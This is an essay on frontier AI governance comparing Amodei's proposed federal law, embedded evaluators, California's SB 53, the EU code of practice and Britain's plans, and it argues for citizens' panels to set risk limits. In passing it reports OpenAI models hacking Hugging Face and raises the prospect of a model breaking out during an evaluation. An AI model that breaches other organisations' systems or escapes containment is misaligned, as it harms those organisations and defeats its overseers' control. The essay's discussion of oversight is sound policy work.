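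| Arrangement | Is there still time? | Who controls it? | Where citizens could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Yes, Congress has passed no such law | Congress | The limits beyond which an agency may block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Before each new model | The developers, which grant access | The list of harms to investigate |
| California's SB 53 | At each yearly review | The state, though companies write their own safety frameworks | The law's definitions |
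| EU AI Act | When the Commission revises its code of practice | The Commission, though companies set their own risk criteria | The acceptable level of risk |
| Manchester Compact | During 2027 | Governments | Britain's negotiating position |

Amodei lists five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. Companies would have to assess the risks of training and internal use as well as public release, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing. InfoCom reports that the government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Congress would have to set those limits and decide how much improvement is enough. A panel could advise on both before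 an agency drafted the detailed rules, and the agency would then have to respond to the panel's advice under its existing duty to respond to significant comments.

The waiting period shows why the parts of the decision need to be separated. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's 14-day version hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. He and Amodei disagree partly about facts, such as how soon AI could improve itself without people, and evaluators may be able to narrow that disagreement. They may also disagree about how much danger justifies stopping, and neither has a special right to settle that for everyone else.

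Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and could push through an AI bill, although the White House may resist, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies have already supplied much of the text for one. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that covers testing, outside evaluation, disclosure and accountability to government. It would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

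The companies' drafts are most detailed on the points that matter most to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal explains in far more detail how federal rules would override state laws than how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, whereas Amodei's November plan would let states go further than the federal minimum. Public input would be most useful on the thresholds, which have not yet been set.

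Embedded evaluators are already working at Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

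The arrangement has already produced the kind of evidence a panel would need before choosing a waiting period. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but American bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose them or end their access.

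Anthropic's June framework would partly fix this. According to The Decoder, evaluators could not have financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. A regulator that assigned evaluators could also give them a list of harms drawn up with a citizens' panel. The panel wouldn't need to see secret material, and the evaluators could publish a plain-language finding on each harm.

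California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already lists the harms that count, and it defines catastrophic risk in much the same terms as Anthropic's draft bill. It covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of such a harm but sets no minimum likelihood, and companies decide in their own frameworks how to judge the risk.

OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face in July without triggering any of the law's disclosure rules, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording fits the July incident closely, but it might not cover a model that damaged a system without exposing confidential information.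 A panel could help decide whether the law should cover such damage.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's main definitions. The department must take account of input from groups such as academics and industry. The legislature could add a citizens' panel to those groups and require the department to reply to it. The Engaged California programme could run the panel if it chose members from the whole population.

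In the EU, companies also decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, a judgement that the British nuclear regulator made for reactors. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 to help them comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, each company sets its own criteria for whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Commission can challenge the result, but no public body has said what level of risk Europeans will tolerate.

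Nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups took part in drafting the code, but ordinary residents had no comparable role. The Commission already convenes panels chosen by lot, and it could ask one to recommend a limit before it next revises the code. The Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market is a harder problem, because it leaves room to argue that the Act doesn't cover a break-out during an evaluation. Closing that gap would probably take new legislation.

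Britain has the least AI law in place and the most time to develop it. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026, called for an AI bill and a new regulator because no single body coordinates AI regulation. The committee held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. Its listed witnesses include academics, campaigners, companies and regulators, but no panel of ordinary residents. If such a panel recommended a limit on AI risk, nobody would have the power to adopt it until Britain has the new regulator.

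A British citizens' assembly could advise Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to negotiate in 2027. It could spend the first few months of that year on one narrow question, such as how soon a government must tell the public and other countries about a serious AI incident. If Burnham promised beforehand to take the assembly's answer into the negotiations and report back by a fixed date, he would have to explain publicly any weaker rule he agreed to.
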